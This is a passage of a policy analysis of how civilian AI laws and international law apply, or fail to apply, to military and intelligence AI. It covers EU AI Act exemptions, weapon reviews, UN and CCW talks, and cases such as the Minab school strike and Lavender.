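| Company sells the model for power-line inspection | Inside, if the company has joined | Inside, possibly high-risk | The company | Do not reach a private user |
| Army adapts it for reconnaissance | Army's copy outside, civilian copies in doubt | Army's use exempt, civilian copies still inside | Nobody for the army's use, the company for civilian copies | Outside, as a national security system |
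| Army lends it to border police | Outside while the army also uses it, on a strict reading | Inside for the police's use, and high-risk | The border police | Inside if it runs separately, probably outside if it runs on the army's system |

### A general-purpose language model

These texts are harder to apply to a language model, because nobody designs it for one purpose. For example, a company might sell an assistant that drafts letters, translates and summarises, and an army might use it to summarise intelligence reports.

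On a strict reading, the Russian code would not cover a model that both banks and staff officers use, even when a bank uses it, because the model is not exclusively civil. This could exclude almost any popular model. The code nevertheless has a clause on "general" AI, meaning universal systems, and recommends that the state control its use.

The EU's exemption covers the army's use, but it names only "AI systems". The Act regulates general-purpose models separately and places duties on the companies that supply them. Other exclusions in Article 2, such as those for research, name both systems and models, so the omission of models here looks deliberate, or at least hard to explain as an oversight. A company that sells its model to the public therefore keeps its duties as a model provider after the army becomes a customer. If it supplied a model only to armies, the literal text would not clearly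 exempt the model, although a court might well find that result absurd.

The army then shares its assistant with the immigration office, which uses it on asylum interviews. According to the Commission's draft, producing neutral summaries for the file is a preparatory task that can fall outside the high-risk category. If the assistant also marks doubtful statements, it is high-risk, so the same software can become high-risk when an official types a different request.

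Who is responsible for this depends on how the provider described the product. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for nearly everything, the Commission's draft treats it as intended for high-risk uses too. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded asylum work, the immigration office changes the assistant's purpose by using it for that work and takes on the provider's duties.

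In the United States, the same AI assistant can be a national security system on a classified military network and ordinary software at the tax office. The memorandum's test handles this case fairly easily because it depends on whether the AI is part of a national security system in the particular use.

### What nobody can check afterwards

The crossing rule assumes that a new user can bring a finished military system up to civilian standards. The border police would have to learn what footage the army used, who labelled it and which errors the army accepted. The army may have classified all of this information, and the company may not have documented the original model if it was never high-risk.

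Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, put this problem to several specialists. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights network EDRi said that checking a military system when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected data, trained the model or built in their assumptions. Ajanovic also said that military systems tend to treat people as potential threats. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX said that a single check would not be enough because military AI may keep changing.

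Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed the idea that military AI has no governance, since procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. That is a fair correction, but those standards are designed for military users. An army might accept a model that mistakes some farmers for soldiers if an analyst checks every alert. The army's certificate would be of little help to a border patrol that sends officers out in response to every alert.

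Testing can solve part of the problem. The police could fly the drones over volunteers and measure how often the model misses people or mistakes deer for them, at night and in snow. But this would not show whether the army gathered its images lawfully, or which rare situations the training data lacked. The responsible choice would often be to retrain the model on documented data or not to borrow it, but a police force in a hurry has little reason to do either.

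### FaRADAI and EU-GUARDIAN

The EU is funding technology that could move between civil and military use. A European Parliament committee text (2025) argued for using EU programmes to support dual-use and defence technology, partly because of "mutually beneficial spill-over effects" between the two.

Besliu examined two European Defence Fund projects. FaRADAI (€18 million), whose participants include the German defence company HENSOLDT, develops AI that can adapt in military settings where data are scarce. EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million), led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the handling of cyber incidents across military networks. Both companies also work on dual-use technology. Indra offers IndraMind, a product for defence operations and for modernising civil infrastructure, and HENSOLDT makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft.

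HENSOLDT confirmed that its mission computers are in operational use, but said that neither they nor its military sensors have been used for civilian purposes. It referred all questions about FaRADAI to the project's coordinator and the responsible EU authority. Besliu quotes no reply from Indra and reports that neither company explained what internal controls keep data, knowledge and tools from passing between military and civilian work. The lack of explanation is not evidence that anything has crossed, but it does show that outsiders can learn little by asking the companies.

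The crossing rule would affect the two projects differently. If Indra adapted EU-GUARDIAN's software to protect an electricity company's network, the Act would cover the new use. But the Commission's draft excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category for critical infrastructure, so the new use might bring few duties.

The technology transferred out of FaRADAI may be a method for learning from few examples instead of a finished product. If HENSOLDT built a new civilian system with that method, it would have to comply as the provider from the start and could document its own data. Reusing a model already trained on military data would be more difficult, because the new product would include the undocumented part.

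No EU institution tracks a funded system after its project ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". Besliu contrasts this with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees systems from development to deployment, but GAO's findings about monitoring at the Pentagon weaken the contrast.

Gambula thinks the EU cannot copy the American arrangement, because its member states keep control of their own defence. European frameworks, such as the reference system for defence standards, could give national authorities a shared baseline, but each government decides whether to use them.

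## Rules that still apply to exempted systems

Governments that exempt military AI from their codes and laws rarely claim that no rules apply to it. Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act refers to international law, and Russia argues at the UN that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Several bodies of law and a number of non-binding declarations do apply, but few of them contain a rule about software, and even fewer let anyone outside the armed forces examine it.

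### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026 (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). Humanitarian law doesn't mention such programs, but its main duties, set out in Additional Protocol I, fall on whoever plans or decides on an attack. An officer who approves a target suggested by a program therefore has the same duties as one who identifies a target without it.

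Under the rule of distinction, officers may attack only fighters and military objectives. A bridge counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An officer who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must assume that they are.

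A program usually represents doubt as a score, and the law sets no score at which doubt ends. Suppose a program examines the telephone records of 100,000 men in a city, 2,000 of whom are fighters. It flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The list would contain 1,800 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so a person on it would be slightly more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. An officer who attacked people just because they were on the list would violate the rule, but using the list to decide where to send a reconnaissance drone might not. To judge which uses the rule allows, the officer needs to know the program's error rate in that city, which even its maker may not know.

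Proportionality requires officers to compare the expected civilian harm with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can help to estimate the harm, for instance by counting telephones in a building, though this count will miss small children and a family that arrived after the last update. Software can't settle the comparison, because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying a radar. A headquarters might set a fixed limit anyway, by letting the program approve any strike with fewer than five expected civilian deaths. That would be hard to defend, since four deaths could easily be excessive if the target is a parked lorry.

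Precaution requires officers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so better software can raise the standard. If a program can bring up that morning's footage of a house in seconds, an officer has little excuse for not checking the footage.

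Speed can also make checks worse. Four officers who split 300 suggested targets a day have less than ten minutes for each, even if they work twelve hours and do nothing else. Many participants in the UN's June 2026 meeting on military AI worried about this, according to Klare. But a long list is a poor excuse for rushed checks, because no rule obliges an army to work through it.

These three rules bind states that never joined the Protocol, including the United States, because they are also customary law. Enforcement is much weaker. An army investigates its own soldiers, and the International Criminal Court can act only in some conflicts. A war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, so an officer who honestly trusted a bad recommendation would probably not be guilty. The state may still owe compensation, but the victims would need evidence of what the program recommended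 and who checked it, and the army holds those records. The Protocol provides for a fact-finding commission, but it needs the consent of the states concerned, and states have hardly ever used it.

### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Article 36 applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield, so it is the closest equivalent in humanitarian law to the checks in the AI Act. The test is whether the weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances".

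The Protocol doesn't prescribe a procedure, but reviews tend to follow a similar order. For the drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model, the ministry's lawyers first establish what it does and how the army normally intends to use it. They then check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as treaties ban blinding lasers and chemical weapons, and find that none does. Next they apply the general prohibitions, above all those on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target.

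The last point is the difficult one for AI. The lawyers need test results to see how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, and an error rate that is acceptable in an empty desert may be unacceptable near farms. They could therefore approve the drone for some kinds of terrain only, reject it, or send it back for changes. Such a review covers the weapon's normal use and does not replace the commander's judgment before each attack.

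About 175 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, China, the United Kingdom and every EU member. The United States, Israel, India, Turkey, Pakistan and Iran have not. The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. Some lawyers argue that every state must review its weapons, since it cannot otherwise be sure they are lawful, but not all governments accept this.

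Far fewer states are known to carry out reviews. Estimates usually put the number with a standing procedure at around 20 or fewer, including Australia, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The real number may be higher, because the Protocol does not require states to publish their procedures or results. For the same reason, outsiders usually cannot find out whether a particular drone passed, or on what conditions.

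A program that only recommends targets may escape review altogether. It is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so review depends on whether it is a "means or method of warfare", which Article 36 also covers. The argument against is that armies have always planned attacks with maps, radios and spreadsheets, which don't go through legal review. The argument for is that the program, unlike those tools, proposes whom to kill. If officers normally follow its ranking, it affects which people and buildings the army attacks at least as much as the choice of missile does, and it changes the army's method of attack.

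The argument for review seems stronger for a dedicated targeting program than for a general language model that summarises reports, but Article 36 does not settle the question, and each government decides for itself. A review would also need a different approach, because a targeting program has no direct physical effect on people, and whether it leads to unlawful attacks depends largely on the data and on how its users check it. Lawyers would have to examine how staff work as well as the software.

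### Human rights law

Human rights law matters most to people whom an intelligence service watches in peacetime, when humanitarian law does not apply, but it also continues in war. Privacy International (2026), a British campaign group, reminded delegates at the UN's June meeting that human rights law applies throughout the life of an AI system, in peace and war. The International Court of Justice took much the same view of war in 1996, but added that humanitarian law determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary. Human rights law therefore changes little about which targets an officer may attack, but it can add a court to hear claims.

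The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears claims against states in the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 it largely declined to apply the convention to the active fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008. But in July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, it held Russia responsible for unlawful attacks in Ukraine. A similar claim about a strike that software had recommended is therefore at least conceivable. Russia left the convention in September 2022, so the court cannot hear complaints about anything Russia has done since.

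In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required independent authorisation at the start, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards. It found the British system deficient partly because warrants did not have to identify the kinds of search terms that analysts would use. The court was not ruling on AI, but the same reasoning ought to apply to a program that ranks telephone records, because such a program, like a search term, determines whose communications an analyst reads.

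Secrecy is less of an obstacle to legal challenges at the European Court of Human Rights than elsewhere. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court let a journalist challenge Russia's covert surveillance law without proving that anyone had listened to his calls, because Russia offered no effective remedy. The American framework on AI in national security gave suspects no comparable right.

Outside Europe, the main human rights treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life and privacy. The United States has ratified it but does not allow individuals to complain to the UN committee that monitors it, and has long denied that the covenant applies to its actions abroad. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. A resident of either country who suspects that an algorithm has flagged them must rely on domestic law.

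### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation that includes the Strasbourg court, has also written a treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it.

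The treaty covers AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf. States are also expected to address the risks from other private uses in some way. Among other duties, states must ensure that people can challenge decisions in which AI played a substantial part.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention has one sentence on defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took it almost word for word from the organisation's 1949 founding statute, so it reflects an old limit on the organisation rather than a new decision about AI. The treaty's explanatory report adds that other international law still covers defence.

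The national security clause lets each government choose whether to apply the treaty to, for example, its intelligence service. A state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that these are "conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. The defence clause offers no such choice, because it excludes defence from the treaty entirely.

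The condition mostly repeats duties that states already have, and it creates no new safeguard for someone on a watch list. It is useful mainly because it stops a government from arguing that the exemption also suspends human rights. The treaty requires each state to set up an independent body to oversee compliance, but that body need not review activities the state has exempted.

The convention's national security clause is also broader than the EU's in one respect. The AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for national security, whereas the convention's clause covers any activity "related to" its protection. A government could therefore argue that the convention imposes no requirements on a program that the police share with an intelligence service. The explanatory report limits this argument but does not rule it out, because it says ordinary police work remains covered as long as national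 security is not at stake. Parties report to one another periodically on what they have done, and the treaty has no court or inspectors of its own.

### NATO, the Political Declaration and the summits

Governments have been more willing to discuss military AI in non-binding documents. The table lists the main ones. All of them cover decision-support software as well as weapons, while the treaty talks cover only autonomous weapons.

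| Document | Date | Supporters | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use | October 2021 | All members, then 30 and now 32 | Each member, with advice from a NATO board |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | February 2023, revised November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Nobody outside the endorsing states |
| Call to Action, The Hague summit | February 2023 | About 60 states | Nobody |
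| Blueprint for Action, Seoul summit | September 2024 | 61 states | Nobody |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña summit | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | Nobody |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 | December 2024 | 159 votes in favour, 2 against | Nobody |

NATO's six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Most closely follow the Pentagon's five from the year before. NATO added lawfulness, under which allies develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. The principles could have some practical effect when allies share software, because a Dutch officer who receives target suggestions from an American program has a reason to ask how the Americans tested it. But NATO cannot stop a member from using a system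 that does not meet the principles.

The United States led the Political Declaration. Its ten measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials of the most consequential uses, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures closely follow the Pentagon's own rules, adapted so that other governments could accept them. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this measure.

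The declaration depended heavily on its sponsor, the United States. Washington has since suspended work on it, despite considerable support among like-minded states, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Other states can still follow the measures, and the American directive on autonomous weapons contains several of them, but the effort to recruit more states and compare how they apply the text has stopped.

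The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to bring in companies and researchers and to look beyond autonomous weapons. At The Hague, the United States and China endorsed the resulting text. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Seoul text was more specific and included a provision that states keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. China and about 30 other states present declined to sign it.

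The United States and China, which have the most advanced military AI, did not sign the most recent text at the summit in A Coruña, Spain. The number of supporters fell from 61 to 35, which is a setback, although governments can add their names later. Kenya will hold a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security notes that Washington has not rejected these summits the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

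### Military AI at the UN General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on matters like this do not bind states, but every member can vote on them and no single state can block them. Resolution 79/239 was the assembly's first on AI in the military domain as a whole. It affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to the matters it governs throughout the life cycle of military AI. Governments disagree about what those matters are, for instance whether Article 36 covers a targeting program.

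Resolution 80/58, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, was adopted in December 2025 with the support of an overwhelming majority (Small Wars Journal, 2026). It provided for a meeting rather than new principles. States, researchers and companies met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the first discussion of military AI under a formal UN mandate. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants agreed that they should talk again, but they agreed on little else.

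Most states wanted a permanent UN forum, and many saw a working group open to all members as the obvious choice, according to Just Security. The United States stayed away, having argued that a UN decision on the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. Russia attended, opposed binding measures and insisted that any forum work by consensus, which would let one state block any result. Without a consensus rule, the forum could adopt recommendations that the strongest armies ignore. The sponsors may offer Washington and Moscow a veto, which is probably necessary to get them to take part but would make strict rules unlikely.

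In October 2026 the UN was launching an initiative on the military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). But no UN body has the power to inspect an army's software.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks cover only autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The protocols bind the states that accept them. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which confirms that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons.

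Since 2023 the group's task had been to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). Its provisional text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes lethal autonomous weapon systems much as the ICRC and the American directive do. The drone that searches for tanks fits, but a headquarters program that ranks targets for an officer does not, so even a strict treaty based on this description would leave it to the general law. The chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UN, 2026, transcript).

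States disagree about whether new law is necessary. Opponents argue that distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every weapon, and that a ban could exclude weapons that hit the right target more often than frightened soldiers do. Supporters reply that the drafters of these rules had in mind people who assess a target shortly before they attack it. With an autonomous weapon, the commander decides hours earlier and may not know which vehicle it will hit. Existing law does not specify how much the commander has to know, how long the weapon may search, or whether it may select people as targets. The supporters' argument seems better on this point, because both sides can accept the same three rules and still disagree about whether a particular drone is lawful.

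On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move towards negotiations on AI weapons, as Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Five states voted against and nine abstained. A Peruvian ambassador had already proposed a mandate to finish a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year for two years.

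The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. It decides by consensus, which in practice gives every party a veto, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed during the last night. On Friday afternoon the draft provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". By about two on Saturday morning it proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by half past three. The final version asks the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

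The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward", according to JURIST, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots considered it diluted. The mandate goes somewhat further than the previous one, because the experts must now produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But Russia or the United States can still veto the text, or accept its content and veto making it binding. The ICRC regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". It had published a working paper in August on what such rules should include (ICRC, 2026).

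Even a binding protocol would leave much to the states, because the CCW has no inspectors and applies only in armed conflict. It would not cover a police force that used an armed drone against rioters, for example. Supporters of a stricter treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But Russia, China and the United States joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one too.

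## Whether the exemptions leave a governance gap

Much existing law still applies to exempted systems, but a governance gap remains wherever none of it is both specific enough to guide conduct and enforceable by outsiders. Defenders of the exemptions have a stronger case than critics usually acknowledge, but it is much stronger for some safeguards than for others.

### The case for exempting defence

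Civilian AI rules are based on the idea that a system should not harm the people it affects, but a weapon is supposed to harm some of them. An artillery unit can't explain its choice of target to the enemy crew the way a bank can explain a refused loan to a customer. States wrote humanitarian law for this situation, and its tests are more useful, such as whether a building is a military objective and how many civilians an attack is likely to kill.

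The ICRC starts from existing law in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), although it also wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. It interprets the duty of legal review broadly, to cover software that influences how soldiers use a weapon. If governments accepted that interpretation, a targeting program would need a legal review before any army used it.

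Secrecy is an obstacle to public audits. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eight marines got past a system trained to recognise marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes the test as a warning about unreliable AI. The test also shows why an army would not want to publish its failures. If an enemy learned that a drone missed tanks under a certain kind of netting, it could hide its tanks under that netting.

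The bodies that write the codes often have no power over the military, as in Russia and China. If their codes claimed to cover the military, it would probably ignore them, and that could weaken the codes' authority over everyone else.

Defence ministries also have means of control that ethics committees lack. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) points out that a ministry buying a system specifies how people and machines will work together, has lawyers review the system and checks that it works. A ministry can refuse to pay for a drone that fails its trials, whereas a company that breaks a voluntary code risks some damage to its reputation.

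Accuracy is also in an army's own interest. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. The study also found that special operations succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell.

### Where the existing rules run out

Humanitarian law regulates attacks in some detail, but it regulates much less how developers build the software used in them. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, imagine a program that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where many migrant workers use them. A program that counts civilians near a target might also miss people in wheelchairs because its training data included too few of them.

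Bruun and Bo argue that humanitarian law may already oblige armies to reduce such bias, but that states and experts have yet to work out the specific requirements. An officer therefore can't look up how much testing is enough, and a court would have little to judge the army against. States have also reached no consensus on the legal status of language models in armed conflict, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

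The ICRC has proposed measures that would fill much of the gap. It recommends that data represent the place where an army will use a system, that developers retest a system after any change that alters its effects, and that users learn the limits of the testing. Most of these recommendations would be unnecessary if the law already stated them explicitly.

Crootof notes that neither international nor American law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war. Victims are also unlikely to recover much from the software's maker, because American military contractors are protected from product liability.

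Procurement controls only what the buyer asks for. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* concludes that procurement rules can put responsible AI into practice, "but only if deliberately structured to do so". Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

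The secrecy argument rules out public audits but not every audit by outsiders. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposed framework for military AI agents, would keep technical details classified but let civilian overseers learn that an incident had happened, who was held accountable and what the army had corrected. Legislators with access to classified material could serve as these overseers in many countries.

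The law of war mostly does not cover domestic security uses of AI, which leaves human rights law and whatever privacy law the country has.

Internal rules are also easy to undo. In August 2022 the Pentagon released an action plan on civilian harm that included using AI to reduce the risk, and it hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that under Hegseth the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the jobs and closed the institutions. NSPM-11 similarly replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, that Congress, not the executive alone, should set the limit on domestic surveillance. In late October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put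 Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for statutory limits.

Some of the apparent gap may be covered by rules that the public can't see. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey partly because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, and a researcher can't tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Unpublished rules may guide officers well, but they close only part of the gap because most outsiders can't enforce rules they can't read.

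### Seven safeguards and three systems

Most civilian codes and AI laws contain some version of the seven safeguards in the table below. For each safeguard, the table lists the nearest binding rule for a program that suggests targets, a drone that searches an area for tanks, and a program that ranks telephone companies' records for an intelligence service in the EU. "Yes" means the rule is reasonably specific and a court or independent body can enforce it.

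| Safeguard | Targeting program | Autonomous drone | Intelligence program in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, current data | No specific rule, though officers must verify targets | No specific rule | Yes |
| Documentation | No | No | Partly, for interception in bulk |
| Checks for bias | Perhaps implied by humanitarian law | Perhaps implied by humanitarian law | Yes |
| Testing before use | Disputed whether Article 36 applies | Article 36 review, which the state carries out itself | Partly, through regular re-examination |
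| Human decision | An officer must judge each attack, but enforcement is weak | Disputed how much is necessary | Yes |
| Notice to the person | No, only a general duty to warn civilians of some attacks | No, only a general duty to warn civilians of some attacks | Partly, and only afterwards |
| Redress | Compensation between states, rarely for individuals | Compensation between states, rarely for individuals | Yes |

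Neither military column contains a plain "yes". The human decision on a suggested target comes closest, because the law clearly assigns it to the officer. But the law doesn't set a minimum for how long the officer must take or how much information they must have, so an officer who approves a target after a few seconds has still, in a limited sense, made the decision.

The EU column looks much better than the AI Act's exemption suggests. It rests mainly on *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the EU's Court of Justice also set conditions for the automated analysis of telephone and internet records. The criteria must be reliable and non-discriminatory, and the intelligence service must re-examine them regularly. A person must recheck every match before the service takes any measure against someone. The service must also notify anyone it has singled out once doing so no longer endangers its work.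 The requirement to keep records of bulk interception comes from the Strasbourg court's *Big Brother Watch* judgment.

If the service collected the records with its own equipment, only the more general requirements of the European Court of Human Rights might apply. Protections would be weaker outside Europe. In the United States, a special court supervises some foreign intelligence surveillance, but the national security rules on AI don't require notice to suspects. In practice, residents of Russia and China have no independent body to complain to.

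### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war that began on 28 February 2026, or about 340 a day (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Officials have spoken openly about the role of Palantir's Maven Smart System in these strikes. The system combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications in one picture. A commander could pick a target, get a suggested unit and weapon, and order the strike from the same screen.

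Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did within Maven. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it for target identification. Air Force Times adds that it ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic denied that Claude drew up target lists. Automatic legal justifications are a separate worry, because they could produce a complete paper trail for a decision that nobody had thought about.

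On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156, including 120 children, to at least 175. ProPublica recounts that President Trump told reporters Iran was responsible. However, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the US military's preliminary investigation pointed to an American strike. A person familiar with the targeting and a US official gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account, and the paper attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

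The military had classified the school's site as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Under US doctrine, "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the school.

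AI was probably not the direct cause of the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be to blame, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who fault the people who maintain the target lists. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Klare, however, cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

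Even if no program chose the school, software helped the force attack more than 1,000 targets in a day, which presumably left less time to notice that the images of the school were seven years old. Witnesses at a September hearing similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

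A civilian ethics code without a military exemption would probably not have saved the school. The Pentagon already had a principle that AI should be reliable, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office had reported long-standing deficiencies in the database system, but nobody had the power to insist on repairs.

A binding rule enforced by inspectors might have helped. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Seven-year-old images would be hard to defend under a similar American rule for targeting, and an inspector could have asked about the unconnected database before the war.

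Outsiders have achieved little since the strike. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. In July, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon still had not released them when O'Connor wrote in late November.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. Their report isn't binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war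 crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Ukraine

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was male. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

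According to Besliu, the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200 used face recognition software from the company Corsight, together with Google Photos, to help identify potential targets. Corsight claims that its product can recognise people when less than half of their face is visible. Critics fear this will lead to misidentification.

The reports about Lavender make it harder to argue that an ethics code would help. By the officers' account, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct, and approved wide use of the list. So it had tested the system and kept a person in the decision, as most ethics codes ask. The objection is that the army accepted an error rate of about one in ten and then barely checked the names, and humanitarian law is better suited than a code to judging that.

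The International Criminal Court also provides outside scrutiny of the war in Gaza. It issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister in November 2024, but its public summary does not mention targeting software. A code that covered military sales might have affected Corsight more than the army, by giving the company's staff or investors a reason to question the contract.

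The evidence from Ukraine is thinner, and much of it comes from companies promoting their own products. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2023 that the company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Ukrainian firms make drones that lock onto a target chosen by an operator and finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. These are usually semi-autonomous weapons under the American definition. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who considered the Minab strike an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

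Ukraine is probably the best example for defenders of the exemptions. A clause like the Russian code's ban on systems capable of harm would have forbidden Ukrainian companies from building weapons to repel an invasion. The ICRC recommends full retesting when a software update alters a system's effects, but doing this after every update could take longer than Russian jammers need to adapt. Developers could still quickly test a system against photographs of tractors and ambulances, but a civilian code is unlikely to describe such a test.

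### Algorithms on French telephone networks

French intelligence services use algorithms to search telephone and internet connection data for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. A 2015 law allows this, and three algorithms were running at the end of 2019, according to the independent commission that oversees the services. In 2024, Parliament extended the method on a trial basis to threats such as foreign interference. The patterns and the algorithms' error rates are secret.

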